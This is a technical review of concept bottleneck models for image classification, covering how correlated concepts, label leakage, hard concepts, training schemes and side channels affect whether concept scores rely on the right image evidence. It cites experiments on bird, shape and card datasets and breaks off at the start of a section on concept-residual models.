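Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, tested what networks learn in practice when concepts occur together. For each training set, they generated 10,000 pictures containing two to four objects drawn from six shapes. They trained only the concept predictor, which had to report which shapes were present. In one series, they varied how often the torus and the icosphere (a ball with flat triangular faces) appeared together. They tested the networks on pictures in which all shapes varied freely.

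Accuracy on the torus stayed high throughout, but accuracy on the icosphere dropped once the correlation reached about 0.9. If each shape appears in half of the pictures, a correlation of 0.9 means that both shapes are present or both are absent in 95% of them. With less training data, accuracy on the icosphere dropped at lower correlations, so the number of pictures that show one shape without the other matters as well as their share.

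Heidemann and colleagues also made each of the 15 possible pairs co-occur perfectly. The table shows five of them.

| Shapes that always occur together | Accuracy on the first (%) | Accuracy on the second (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cube and torus | 44.0 | 100.0 |
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5 | 43.1 |
| Cone and icosphere | 87.1 | 57.8 |
| Cube and sphere | 66.1 | 78.4 |
| Sphere and icosphere | 72.5 | 72.0 |

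In each row, the accuracies add up to about 144%, as one would expect if the network makes the same prediction for both concepts. If pictures with two, three and four different shapes are equally common, any two shapes are both present or both absent in 44% of the test pictures. A network that makes the same prediction for both can predict both correctly in those pictures, but only one correctly in the other 56%. The sum is between 142.6% and 146.2% for all 15 pairs.

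The pairs differ in the evidence behind the shared answer. The cube's 44.0% is what a predictor would score by looking only for a torus. The sphere and icosphere scores fit a predictor that looks for either shape, or for both together. Heidemann and colleagues suggest that predictors usually rely on the cone and torus because those shapes' distinctive features make them easy to learn.

Perfect co-occurrence also affected other shapes. When the cube always appeared with the torus, accuracy on the cylinder fell to 77.2%, although the cylinder appeared independently of both. The cube and cylinder look alike, and a network that never has to recognise cubes may not learn features that would also help with cylinders. Training a separate network for each shape raised the cylinder's accuracy to 98.3% but left the cube's almost unchanged, so it did not solve the problem of separating the cube from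 the torus.

Evidence from photographs is weaker but supports the same conclusion. Among the CUB concept pairs that Heidemann and colleagues could test, 119 have a correlation of at least 0.6. Some of the strongest correlations are between neighbouring parts of the same colour, such as a blue forehead and a blue crown. For strongly correlated pairs, accuracy was lower on birds with only one of the two attributes than on birds with both or neither.

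Two tests gave conflicting results for the numbers 1 and 2 on German traffic signs. Accuracy on signs with only one of the numbers suggested that the network had learned "1" better. But removing the 1 from an example sign barely changed either score, while removing the 2 changed both. Heidemann and colleagues suspect that other features of the signs also help predict the numbers, which comparing one pair of concepts at a time can't reveal.

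### More varied combinations

A training set doesn't need to include every combination of concepts. When Furby and colleagues used random three-card hands of playing cards, the relevance was mostly well placed, although the training set had only 7,000 pictures and a full deck allows 22,100 different hands. Relevance was also well placed when the hands were balanced by type, which made some cards occur together more often than others, so a moderate amount of co-occurrence was apparently harmless.

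In the restricted deck, the pictures contained only six different hands and eleven cards. Furby and colleagues explain the misplaced relevance by saying that the two, three and four of hearts always appeared together, but in their list of hands the three also appears in a straight with the four of clubs and the five of diamonds. Only two pairs of cards always appeared together: the two and four of hearts, and the six and nine of diamonds. Yet even among the remaining cards, relevance was on the correct card for only a few, mainly the four of clubs and the four of spades.

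A likely reason is that any card that identifies the hand also reveals the other two cards. The five of diamonds appeared in three hands, and no other card appeared in exactly those three, but a network can still infer it from the ten of hearts alone or from the three of hearts and the four of clubs together. So besides having no two perfectly correlated concepts, a dataset has to contain images in which the other concepts together don't determine whether a given concept is present.

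Even the four of clubs was only a partial success. The relevance map highlighted the correct card, but it didn't show that the concept's score also contained information about the rest of the hand. The score could accurately predict whether the six and nine of diamonds were present.

Raman and colleagues varied how many combinations of concept labels appeared in a training set, keeping 25% to 100% of them and only the images that had those combinations. They measured locality intervention, the largest difference in a concept's score between real images with the same label for that concept. This difference fell as the number of combinations grew. With half of the combinations, it was 0.06 on synthetic pictures of eight shapes and 0.14 on CUB and COCO.

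This supports the case for varied data, but removing combinations also removed training images, and a network trained on fewer images makes more mistakes of every kind. The problem is especially clear on CUB, where class-level labels give each species a single combination, so dropping half of the combinations also drops half of the species. A network that had learned to recognise species would probably also improve as more species were added back.

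Class-level labels are the same for every image of a species, so adding species with new combinations of concepts helps only partly. A species with black wings and a white tail makes wing colour a less reliable clue to tail colour, but a predictor can still recognise the species by its head and infer the tail colour from that. To stop this, the training data needs birds of the same species with different tail colours, each labelled with its own colour.

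Edited images could help separate concepts that usually occur together. If a training set included both normal blue jays and blue jays with yellow crowns, the network could not reliably infer crown color from the species. Heidemann and colleagues suggest generating synthetic data in which concepts are independent. Most of the generated images may have to be discarded, since SUB's creators kept only about 5% of the altered birds they generated for that test set. The edits would also have to leave the rest of the bird unchanged, or the network could learn to use the generator's side effects as evidence for the new attribute.

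### Giving exceptions more weight

If a dataset already contains some exceptions, one can make them count for more. Heidemann and colleagues multiplied the loss on pictures with only one of two co-occurring shapes by a weight w. If such pictures make up a share ε of the training set, their share of the total weight becomes

wε / (wε + 1 − ε)

With a correlation of 0.88, ε is about 6%, and giving the exceptions a weight of 12 raises their share of the total weight to 43%. Showing each exception twelve times as often would have the same effect on average.

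| Concept and co-occurring shape | Correlation | Weight | Accuracy without weighting (%) | Accuracy with weighting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icosphere (torus) | 0.88 | 12 | 93.4 | 97.0 |
| Cube (cone) | 0.89 | 12 | 91.9 | 95.2 |
| Icosphere (torus) | 0.94 | 14 | 71.9 | 80.6 |
| Cube (cone) | 0.94 | 18 | 75.6 | 83.2 |

The gains are clear, but accuracy stays below that of networks trained on uncorrelated images. Weighting increases the influence of the exceptions without adding new ones, so the network still has few different examples to learn from. At a correlation of 1, there are no exceptions to weight, so concept labels alone can't separate the two concepts. Training then needs other information, such as the location of each concept, which Heidemann and colleagues suggest marking in a few images.

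These experiments had only one pair of correlated concepts. In CUB, the 112 concepts form 6,216 pairs, and an image that is an exception for one pair can be typical for hundreds of others. A mislabelled image also looks like an exception, so weighting exceptions more heavily would give some of the wrong labels the most influence.

### Features shared within a group

A different approach leaves the images alone and penalises the model for using the same features for unrelated concepts. Jayaraman, Sha and Grauman (2014), in *Decorrelating Semantic Visual Attributes by Resisting the Urge to Share*, did this well before CBMs took their current form. They described each image by a list of features and trained a linear classifier for every attribute, where w_dj is the weight of feature d for attribute j. They also sorted the attributes into groups S₁ to S_L, such as all belly colours or all beak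 shapes, much as ProtoCBM later sorted its concepts by body part. Their penalty, added to the usual classification loss, is

λ Σ_d Σ_l √( Σ_{j ∈ S_l} w_dj² )

The square root makes the penalty smaller when concepts in the same group share a feature. If "black tail" and "brown tail" both give a feature a weight of 1, the penalty is √2, or about 1.4. If "black tail" and "black wing" both give it a weight of 1, the penalty is 2, the same as if they used different features.

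The penalty's benefit has to come from sharing features within groups, although Jayaraman and colleagues describe its effect as competition between groups for features. Neither the penalty nor the loss combines weights from different groups, so for a given λ, the best weights for the tail attributes would be the same without the wing attributes. A feature of the beak might help to recognise a brown belly by coincidence, but it is unlikely to help with yellow, red and white bellies too. The penalty therefore favours features that are useful for bellies in general.

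Sharing features among the tail-colour concepts may not stop the model from using head colour to predict them. If most birds have heads and tails of the same colour, a feature for head colour helps to predict every tail colour.

Jayaraman and colleagues trained attribute classifiers on some classes and tested them on others, where the attributes occur together in different ways. The table compares their method with training a separate classifier for each attribute, using images of birds, animals and everyday objects. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks images with the attribute above images without it, and a perfect score is 1.

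| Dataset | Test classes | Average precision, separate classifiers | Average precision, group penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | New | 0.184 | 0.211 |
| Animals with Attributes | New | 0.537 | 0.550 |
| Animals with Attributes | Same as in training | 0.669 | 0.648 |
| Everyday objects (aPY-25) | New | 0.273 | 0.299 |
| Everyday objects (aPY-25) | Same as in training | 0.377 | 0.302 |

The choice of groups matters. Average precision on new CUB species was only 0.178 with all attributes in one group or with each in its own. On two of the datasets, the method improved results on new classes but made them worse on familiar ones. This would be expected if the model had stopped using correlations, since they still help when the test classes share them. On CUB, results improved on familiar species too.

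For CUB, Jayaraman and colleagues computed the features separately at each annotated body part, so the weights show which parts a classifier uses. In one example, the ordinary classifier for "brown wing" relied on the head, while theirs relied almost entirely on the wing. There are only a few such examples, but they are more direct evidence than most maps from deep networks, because a feature computed at the wing contains no information about the rest of the bird. In a deep network, two concepts can use different features that both depend on the head.

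The Attribute Prototype Network, a deep classifier from 2020, applied the same kind of penalty to learned attribute vectors. In the same year, Singh and colleagues instead reduced the overlap between the maps of objects that usually appear together. Reducing overlap keeps two concepts from highlighting the same place, but it doesn't determine which place each concept highlights. It would also be wrong for attributes that belong in the same place, such as the colour and shape of a tail.

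### Orthogonal representations and separate evidence

Two vectors are orthogonal when they are at right angles, so that their cosine similarity is 0. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, use this idea in a concept orthogonal loss for CBMs. It acts on the vector qᵢ that the network's last shared layer computes for each image i, just before the concept scores:

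L_COL = (1 − d₁) + λ|d₂|

Here d₁ combines the cosine similarities of image pairs with the same label for a concept, and d₂ combines those of pairs with different labels, both across all concepts. The loss increases the similarity of same-label pairs and pushes the similarity of different-label pairs towards zero.

Despite the name, the loss compares images, not concepts. Suppose two images have the same label for mᵢⱼ of the k concepts. Collecting the terms for each pair gives

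d₁ = Σᵢⱼ mᵢⱼ cos(qᵢ, qⱼ) and d₂ = Σᵢⱼ (k − mᵢⱼ) cos(qᵢ, qⱼ)

The loss therefore depends on how many labels two images share, but not on which ones. Two birds that differ only in the tail affect the loss in the same way as two that differ only in the wings, so it can't train the network to separate those concepts. With class-level labels, two birds of the same species share all k labels, and the loss pulls them together most strongly. This could even make it easier to infer the species from qᵢ.

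On CUB, the loss raised concept accuracy from 93.2% to 96.4% for a jointly trained CBM, from 94.8% to 97.0% for a CEM, and from 96.6% to 97.2% for an independently trained CBM. A model can predict CUB's concepts more accurately by recognising the species better, so these results don't show that the concepts became more separate.

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou also gave each species a background colour that appeared behind it in 80% of the training images but only 30% of the test images. In their own CBM variant, the loss raised species accuracy on these test images from 35.4% to 36.2%. Accuracy varied by about 2.5 points between runs, so this gain is not clear evidence that the loss reduces the use of spurious cues.

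*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) finds a direction for each concept in a trained network's feature space, using a loss to make the directions orthogonal while keeping each one accurate. The method is meant for steering, such as adding one facial attribute to a generated image without adding others that usually accompany it. Because the network is already trained, the method changes how one reads the features but not which pixels they depend on.

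Orthogonality doesn't guarantee that concepts use separate evidence, even when it is imposed on them during training. Suppose a network computes two features from a bird's head, h₁ from its stripes and h₂ from its colour. If "black tail" uses only h₁ and "black wings" uses only h₂, their weight vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are orthogonal, but both scores still come from the head.

Making the scores themselves uncorrelated would be worse. In the example at the start, correct "black tail" and "black wings" scores agree in 95% of images, even if each depends only on its own part. Uncorrelated scores would agree in only 50%, so if the wing score stays correct, the tail score has to be wrong in at least 45% of images. Correlated scores are a fault only when they are more correlated than the true labels or stay correlated on images in which the concepts vary independently.

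### Whether suitable data is enough

Furby and colleagues conclude that accurate labels and varied combinations of concepts are enough for an ordinary CBM to learn to use the right evidence, without changes to the model or the loss.

Raman and colleagues disagree because their models failed to respect locality even on synthetic images with independent shapes. But the ordinary CBM failed only the adversarial test and did well on the masking test, so both sides can be right about it. Varied data removes the reward for using the wrong evidence, but the network remains sensitive to unusual pixels elsewhere in the image.

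The CEM's results are a stronger objection because it also did badly in the masking test, where the masks were not chosen adversarially. Part of the change in its predictions may be a general reaction to a blank patch. Even so, the results suggest that suitable data may be enough for only some designs.

The evidence from real images is also limited. The chest X-ray data doesn't meet Furby and colleagues' own conditions, because software extracted the training labels from written reports and the researchers counted uncertain findings as present. Better labels might have moved more of the relevance into the regions that radiologists had marked, but the experiment can't show whether they would have.

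### Correlations worth keeping

Correlations between concepts are often real, and a model that ignores them gives up useful information. Jayaraman and colleagues' method lost accuracy on familiar classes and failed on some blurred images and very small objects that the ordinary classifier got right. They attribute this to missing context. Recognising other parts of a bird helps when the feathers are too blurred to see.

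Correlations also help when a person corrects some of a model's concepts. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2024) uses them to fill in the rest. Its method sets each uncorrected concept to the average value of the corrected concepts that most often occur with it in the training data. If a person confirms a grey wing and a grey body, for example, the method may fill in a grey tail. It then passes the completed list to the label predictor.

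On CUB, this improved species accuracy when the person had corrected between 20% and 80% of the concepts. The benefit depended on accurate relationships between concepts. When the researchers took the similarities from a CEM's own vectors instead of from the labels, the method lowered species accuracy. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a similar correction step that raised both concept and species accuracy.

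These results are sometimes a reason to keep correlations in a CBM, but they don't show that the concept predictor needs them. Both methods use correlations in a separate step, after a person has corrected some concepts, and that step works whatever evidence the concept predictor used. A designer can therefore train the tail score to depend on the tail and still infer a likely tail colour from the wings afterwards. The designer can then tell users which values come from the image and which are inferred.

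In the method of Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, the separate step replaces the model's prediction for an uncorrected concept with an inferred value even when the relevant part is plainly visible, so a bird with a grey wing, a grey body and a visible white tail may be labelled as having a grey tail. Using the inferred value only when the concept predictor is uncertain would avoid this, provided that its uncertainty reflects whether the tail is visible.

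### When the tail is hidden

When the tail is hidden in a training image, using correlations lowers the training loss. Raman and colleagues suggest that such images may be one reason CBMs learn to predict tail colour from the chest, since nothing else in the photograph can help predict it.

Take the wings and tails from the first example again, and suppose a branch hides the tail of a bird with black wings. The best score for "black tail" is then 0.95, because that is how often black-winged birds in the training data have black tails. If the training loss gives the exceptions a weight of w, the best score becomes

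0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05w)

The score is 0.61 for a weight of 12 and exactly 0.5 for a weight of 19, when the wings no longer provide any information about the tail. It then equals the overall frequency of black tails, as it should if only the tail may count as evidence. When the tail is visible, a predictor that uses it is right with or without the weighting.

The calculation assumes that the wings are the only other clue. With class-level labels, the predictor can still identify the species from the head, and the species determines the tail colour. Weighting pairs of concepts doesn't change that, so the best score for a species that always has a black tail remains close to 1.

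Jayaraman and colleagues avoided the problem by using only CUB photographs in which every annotated part except the left leg and left eye was visible. Their results therefore don't show what the group penalty does when the tail is hidden. With their features, a classifier that used only the tail would then have no evidence, while one that also gave some weight to the wings could still make a good guess.

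## Hard concepts and training without the label's gradient

Hard concepts limit the information the label predictor receives by converting each concept score to 0 or 1. Sequential training prevents the gradient of the label loss from updating the concept predictor. Researchers have proposed both as remedies for leakage, which is a separate problem from making a "black tail" score depend on the tail.

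### How a continuous score carries label information

A continuous concept score reflects an image's distance from the boundary that the concept predictor has learned between images with and without the concept. Images on the same side of the boundary can have different scores, and these differences may contain information unrelated to the concept.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", but the data contained no 4s or 5s, so both labels were false for every image. They trained a concept predictor on these labels, froze it, and trained a label predictor to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two concept scores. The label predictor reached 69% accuracy, whereas the true concept labels would have allowed only 50%.

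Every concept label was 0, so the concept loss pushed all scores towards 0. They never quite reached it, and the small differences between them followed the main direction in which the digit images vary. That direction alone can predict whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

The amount of leakage also depends on design choices unrelated to the concepts. In a synthetic task with three concepts, Mahinpei and colleagues reached 74.5% label accuracy from the true concept labels and 95.9% from the predicted scores. When they used a sigmoid to limit the scores to between 0 and 1, accuracy was 89.5%.

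Joint training rewards the model for leaking extra information through its concept scores. In another synthetic task, the label was whether at least two of three independent facts were true, but the model had concepts for only two of them. Knowing those two facts allows at most 75% accuracy. The jointly trained model exceeded 90%, and each of its two scores also helped to predict the missing fact. Adding an unnamed third unit for the missing fact didn't solve the problem, because the unit didn't reliably learn that fact.

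### Two birds with the same concepts

In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) explain leakage with the example of a cat and a dog that both have fur and a tail. Leakage can also happen with a crow and a grackle that both have black wings and a black tail. Suppose the label predictor computes 100 × (wing score − tail score) and applies a sigmoid to get the probability of a crow.

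| Image | "Black wings" | "Black tail" | Total | Probability of a crow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | 0.97 | 0.93 | 4 | 0.98 |
| Grackle | 0.93 | 0.97 | −4 | 0.02 |
| Either bird, with rounded scores | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

The continuous scores identify the bird, although the two named concepts can't. The small differences between scores barely raise the concept loss, which is 0.1030 per image here and would be 0.1026 if all the scores were 0.95. They lower the label loss from 0.693 to 0.018. In joint training, they therefore reduce the total loss unless λ, the weight on the concept losses, is above about 1,500. Koh and colleagues used a λ of 0.01 for their bird model. They point out that sequential training corresponds to an infinitely large λ, which removes the incentive to encode the label in these differences.

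Correcting a concept can then make the species prediction worse. If someone checks the crow's tail and sets the "black tail" score to 1, the total becomes −3 and the probability of a crow drops to 0.05. Havasi and colleagues found this kind of failure on CUB, where correcting concepts worsened the species predictions of sequential and joint models but improved those of hard models and independently trained ones.

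### Thresholding, sampling and predicting concepts in order

The simplest way to make a concept hard is to set a threshold, such as 0.5, and replace every score above it with 1 and every other score with 0.

Havasi and colleagues use sampling instead. They train the two predictors independently. For a new image, the model draws a 0 or 1 for each concept, with the score as the probability of a 1. It passes the resulting list c to the label predictor and averages the predictions over M = 200 such lists:

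p(y | x) ≈ (1/M) Σₘ p(y | c⁽ᵐ⁾)

This average still depends on the exact scores, so sampling doesn't discard the difference between 0.97 and 0.93. The crow-and-grackle trick fails because the label predictor trains only on true 0s and 1s, so it can't learn a code based on small differences.

Thresholding and sampling treat a hidden tail differently. Suppose 30% of birds have black tails, and a grounded predictor returns 0.3 when the tail is hidden. Thresholding turns this into 0, which counts as evidence against every species with a black tail. With sampling, 30% of the sampled concept lists include a black tail, so the label prediction reflects the uncertainty.

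Drawing each concept separately causes another problem. Imagine a blurred bird that is equally likely to be all black or all brown. The scores for "black wings" and "black tail" are both 0.5, so half of the lists describe a bird with only one of the two, which matches neither possibility. Havasi and colleagues' autoregressive predictor avoids this by predicting the concepts in order:

p(c | x) = Πₖ p(cₖ | x, c₁, …, cₖ₋₁)

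A small network for each concept receives the image features and all the concepts sampled so far. Once the model has sampled "black wings", it can give "black tail" a very high probability. A person's correction can also change the other concepts, including earlier ones, because the model gives more weight to sampled lists of concepts that make the correction probable.

This improves accuracy but works against grounding. The tail concept now receives the wing concept as a direct input, so the model can infer tail colour from wing colour even when the tail is visible.

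The table shows the results on CUB with class-level labels. A concept prediction counts as correct only if all 112 concepts are right.

| Model | All concepts right (%) | Species accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous, independent | 48.1 | 72.8 |
| Continuous, sequential | 46.1 | 73.9 |
| Continuous, joint (λ = 1) | 47.7 | 75.4 |
| Continuous, joint (λ = 0.1) | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| Continuous, joint (λ = 0.01) | 0.1 | 82.1 |
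| Hard | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4 | 81.7 |

The hard model gets all concepts right far more often than the independent continuous one, likely because it trained for 150 epochs and the continuous models for 60. Hard concepts can't be the reason, because both concept predictors minimise the same loss on the same labels and neither receives a gradient from the label predictor. The hard models also had a more powerful label predictor, with two layers instead of one, which may account for some of their higher species accuracy.

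The autoregressive model's two accuracies are almost equal. Each species has its own list of class-level concepts, so a model that recognises the species and reproduces its list would be expected to give this result. Havasi and colleagues didn't test which parts of the image the scores depend on, so this isn't proof that their model works that way.

### From less leakage to better grounding

An argument that hard concepts improve grounding needs roughly these steps:

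1. A continuous score can carry label information beyond its concept.
2. Turning every score into 0 or 1 removes this extra information.
3. If a concept predictor can't pass on extra label information, it has no reason to use evidence from outside the concept's region.
4. Hard concept scores are therefore grounded.

The digit experiments firmly support the claim that continuous scores can carry extra information. The claim that hard concepts remove all of it is only partly right, because they remove the small differences within each score, but a combination of many concepts can still encode the label. Eight yes-or-no concepts have 256 possible combinations, enough to give each of CUB's 200 species its own code.

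Even meaningless concepts can help a model predict the label. Mahinpei and colleagues used "concepts" that recorded only which side of a random plane a digit image fell on. The more of these hard concepts they used, the better a model could tell odd digits from even ones, although continuous scores for the same concepts always worked better.

*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the label predictor with a fixed table of each class's concepts to try to prevent this. A class's score is the sum of its concepts' scores, so there is no label predictor to learn a hidden code. But in training, an image's concept labels can come only from the list for its true class, and the label loss acts directly on the concept scores. Training therefore pushes the concept predictor to recognise the class more than it would in a sequential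 CBM.

Even without the label's gradient, the concept predictor still has a reason to use the wrong evidence, because the concept loss uses class-level labels and so rewards recognising the species whenever the relevant part is hidden. Havasi and colleagues train their hard model's concept predictor without the 0s and 1s that the model later samples, so the hard and continuous versions of the same predictor use exactly the same pixels.

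Thresholding can hide a grounding problem. In the earlier example, where the map peaked on the tail but the score came mostly from elsewhere, painting the tail white lowered the "black tail" score from 0.95 to 0.86. Thresholding removes even this small change, because the concept is 1 in both cases.

### Testing hard concepts

Huang and colleagues included Havasi and colleagues' hard CBM in their trustworthiness benchmark, which measures how often a concept map peaks near the right body part.

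| Network | Ordinary CBM | Hard CBM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 22.6 | 26.4 |
| ResNet34 | 21.1 | 25.2 |
| ResNet152 | 18.9 | 20.6 |
| DenseNet121 | 24.6 | 28.1 |
| DenseNet161 | 26.2 | 20.7 |
| DeiT-Ti | 13.7 | 15.8 |
| DeiT-S | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| Swin-S | 11.7 | 10.4 |

The hard CBM scores higher on six networks and lower on two, with an average gain of 1.1 points. This is far smaller than the gains from prototypes and alignment losses in the same benchmark, and may be due to chance. Any real gain may come from the training method rather than the hard concepts, because the ordinary CBMs trained on both the concept and label losses, while Havasi and colleagues' method trains the concept predictor on concept labels alone. The maps come from gradients, and a threshold has no useful gradient, so the maps presumably describe the concept scores before thresholding.

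In the CUB audit, Saralajew and colleagues tested how much species information survives when continuous concept scores become binary. They trained linear classifiers to predict the species from the frozen scores, once with the original values and once with 0s and 1s. Their BagNet-33 model scores each concept from a single patch 33 pixels wide.

| Model | Concept labels | Species accuracy, continuous scores (%) | Species accuracy, binary scores (%) |
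|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | Class-level | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| CEM | Class-level | 69.7 | 69.5 |
| BagNet-33 | Class-level | 42.8 | 46.0 |
| Ordinary CBM | Instance-level | 57.2 | 52.1 |
| CEM | Instance-level | 52.2 | 38.8 |
| BagNet-33 | Instance-level | 25.2 | 21.8 |

With class-level labels, making the ordinary CBM's scores binary removes almost no species information. BagNet-33 even does slightly better with binary scores. Binary scores can't contain more information than the originals, so they must be easier for the linear classifier to use.

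Saralajew and colleagues also compared the CEM's binary scores with the class-level concept lists of all 200 species. On average, the scores differed from the closest list in 3.9 of 112 concepts, and that list belonged to the correct species 70.5% of the time. A person's annotations of a single photograph differ from the list for its species in about 20 concepts. The model's scores are therefore much closer to a typical member of some species than to what a person could see in the photograph.

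Making the scores binary has a larger effect with instance-level labels, especially for the CEM. The ordinary CBM's binary scores still identify the species in 52.1% of images, compared with 37.5% for classifiers that use the human labels, so binary scores can contain more species information than the labels they are meant to reproduce. Some of this extra information may be legitimate, because a model trained on many noisy labels can predict an attribute more reliably than a single annotator.

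These models trained with continuous scores, which Saralajew and colleagues made binary afterwards. A model designed for hard concepts might behave differently, although Havasi and colleagues' hard CBM also identified 79.5% of species from class-level concepts.

Colamonaco and colleagues' 2026 prototype-grounded model also passes binary concepts to the label predictor. But on CUB the model uses the whole bird, and making the concepts binary does not stop the bird's head from affecting a tail concept.

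### Removing the label's gradient

To measure what the label's gradient does to concept scores, Saralajew and colleagues added the label loss to BagNet-33 with class-level labels.

| Training | Concept accuracy (%) | Concept AUC (%) | Species accuracy, continuous scores (%) | Species accuracy, binary scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss only | 90.4 | 83.2 | 42.8 | 46.0 |
| Concept and label losses | 70.6 | 72.4 | 55.0 | 55.3 |

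Joint training made the concept scores better at identifying species but much worse at predicting their own concepts. Concept accuracy fell below the roughly 80% that a model would get by calling every concept absent. The scores kept the added species information even when they were made binary, so hard concepts would not have fixed the problem. The size of the drop in concept accuracy probably depends on λ. In Havasi and colleagues' experiments, joint training with λ at 0.1 got all the concepts right about as often as sequential training, but with λ at 0.01 it almost never did.

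But removing the label's gradient is not enough to make the concept scores depend on the right part of the image. The BagNet-33 model that predicted tail concepts mostly from the bird's head was trained on the concept loss alone.

Results on Bader and colleagues' pictures of birds with one altered attribute suggest that removing the label's gradient may help a little. On the combined score for detecting the new attribute and dropping the old one, independently trained CBMs beat jointly trained ones by 4 to 12 points with all four kinds of concept label. But none scored above 7, where a perfect score is 100.

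### When sequential training lowers pointing accuracy

Ramachandram's part-factorized CBM, which has one attention map per body part, seems at first to give the opposite result. Ramachandram trained joint and sequential versions with all 312 CUB attributes and with the usual 112. Calibration error measures how far the scores are from the concepts' actual frequencies, and mutual information measures how much information the scores carry about the species.

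| Measure | Joint, 312 concepts | Sequential, 312 concepts | Joint, 112 concepts | Sequential, 112 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy (%) | 89.0 | 77.1 | 82.8 | 69.7 |
| Concept AUC (%) | 75.7 | 77.9 | 79.7 | 82.7 |
| Calibration error | 0.221 | 0.020 | 0.213 | 0.041 |
| Mutual information | 0.660 | 0.321 | 0.716 | 0.639 |
| Pointing accuracy (%) | 70.8 | 64.2 | 70.4 | 64.1 |

Sequential training makes the scores far better calibrated and slightly better at predicting their concepts. It also halves the mutual information when there are 312 concepts, but reduces it by only about a tenth when there are 112. But it lowers pointing accuracy by more than six points.

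The two experiments agree on everything both measured. In each, joint training added species information to the scores and made them worse at predicting their named concepts. Saralajew and colleagues didn't measure where in the image the jointly trained BagNet-33 model's scores came from, so their audit doesn't contradict the difference in pointing accuracy.

Pointing accuracy and leakage can also rise together, because pointing accuracy measures where the attention map peaks, while leakage concerns what information the score carries. For example, the label loss might help the attention find the tail, because a clear view of the tail helps identify the species. The same loss can also train the "black tail" head to respond to the tail's shape as well as its colour, which makes the score a less accurate measure of blackness.

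Ramachandram's model is also unusually well protected against the label loss, because the alignment loss keeps pulling each map towards the annotated part during joint training and the attention layers' learning rate is a tenth of the label predictor's. Saralajew and colleagues' model had no location supervision, so the label loss could move its evidence to whichever patch best identified the species.

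The gap in pointing accuracy may come from longer training of the attention maps rather than from the label loss. Both versions began with the same 10 epochs of concept training, which included the alignment loss. The joint version then trained its attention maps for another 90 epochs, while the sequential version froze them and trained only the label predictor. The joint version's maps were therefore trained for ten times as many epochs. To separate the two explanations, one could train the attention maps and concept heads for the same 90 epochs without the label loss, then freeze them and fit the label predictor.

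## Side channels for information the concepts lack

A side channel is a path from the image to the label that does not pass through the named concepts. Designers add one when they have too few concepts for the task. A CBM with only two concepts, "black wings" and "black tail", could tell a crow from a grackle only by encoding the difference in small variations of its concept scores. A side channel lets the model use a feature that the concepts don't cover, such as the colour of the eye.

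In the simplest design, the side channel adds a term of its own, called the residual, to the total for each species y:

s_y = Σⱼ w_yj ĉⱼ + r_y(x) + b_y

The sum over the concept scores ĉⱼ is the concept part of the prediction, r_y(x) is the residual part, and b_y is a constant. A softmax turns the totals into probabilities p_y. Many designs instead pass unnamed units to the label predictor alongside the concept scores, which gives the same kind of sum if the label predictor is linear.

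The hope is that the residual will carry whatever the concepts lack, so that the concept scores no longer have to.

### What the side channel changes in training

In joint training, two losses act on each concept score. The gradient of the label loss is

∂L_label/∂ĉⱼ = Σ_y (p_y − t_y) w_yj

where t_y is 1 for the true species and 0 for the others. If a crow and a grackle have the same concept scores and there is no residual, each species gets a probability of 0.5, so p_y − t_y is 0.5 in size. If the residual raises the probability of the right species to 0.98, the difference shrinks to 0.02. With the same weights, the label loss then pushes on the concept scores 25 times less.

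Joint training doesn't guarantee that the side channel will keep missing information out of the concept scores, because both paths learn at the same time and the loss doesn't favour the side channel over the scores. When Mahinpei and colleagues added an unnamed unit to capture a missing fact, the unit didn't reliably learn it. The side channel also usually shares layers with the concept predictor, so the label loss can still change the features behind the concept scores through the side channel.

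Sequential training freezes the concept predictor before the side channel starts to learn, so adding a side channel can't change the concept scores.

The concept loss doesn't include the residual, so adding a side channel doesn't change how much that loss rewards recognising the species from the head when labels are class-level. A side channel can therefore remove only one of the incentives to use the wrong evidence, and only in joint training.

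### Unnamed concepts that a user can switch off

Havasi and colleagues added a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no concepts, z, to their hard CBM. One network predicts both the named concepts c and the unnamed ones from the image. Training maximises

log p(c | x) + log E_z[p(y | c, z)]

where E_z averages over values of z drawn from the network's prediction. The second term uses the true concept labels, so the label's gradient reaches the network only through z. It can't act on the concept scores directly, though it can change any layers they share with z.

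A user who wants a prediction based only on the named concepts can switch the side channel off. A small extra network then predicts values of z from c, and the model averages its label predictions over those values. In the example with two concepts, this makes the crow and the grackle equally probable again if both are equally common.

To test the design, Havasi and colleagues trained models on subsets of the concepts. On CUB they used 100 unnamed concepts. The model was about as accurate as a jointly trained CBM with continuous scores when the side channel was on, and about as accurate as a hard CBM trained without one when it was off. Correcting concepts remained effective, although less so on CUB with only one or two groups of concepts.

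Havasi and colleagues also defined a completeness score, I(y; c) / I(y; c, x), the share of the available information about the label that the named concepts supply. On CUB, the score reached 1 before the accuracy of predictions from the true concepts peaked. They explain that a concept label can contain information that the photograph doesn't, such as the colour of a belly that is out of view.

According to the overview in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025), the residual version of post-hoc CBMs works exactly like the sum above. The concept scores come from a network that is already trained, so this residual can't change the image evidence behind them.

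### Keeping the residual separate from the concepts

A residual can also duplicate the concepts. If it encodes tail colour as well as eye colour, the label predictor can ignore the "black tail" score, and correcting that score has little effect. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of preventing this.

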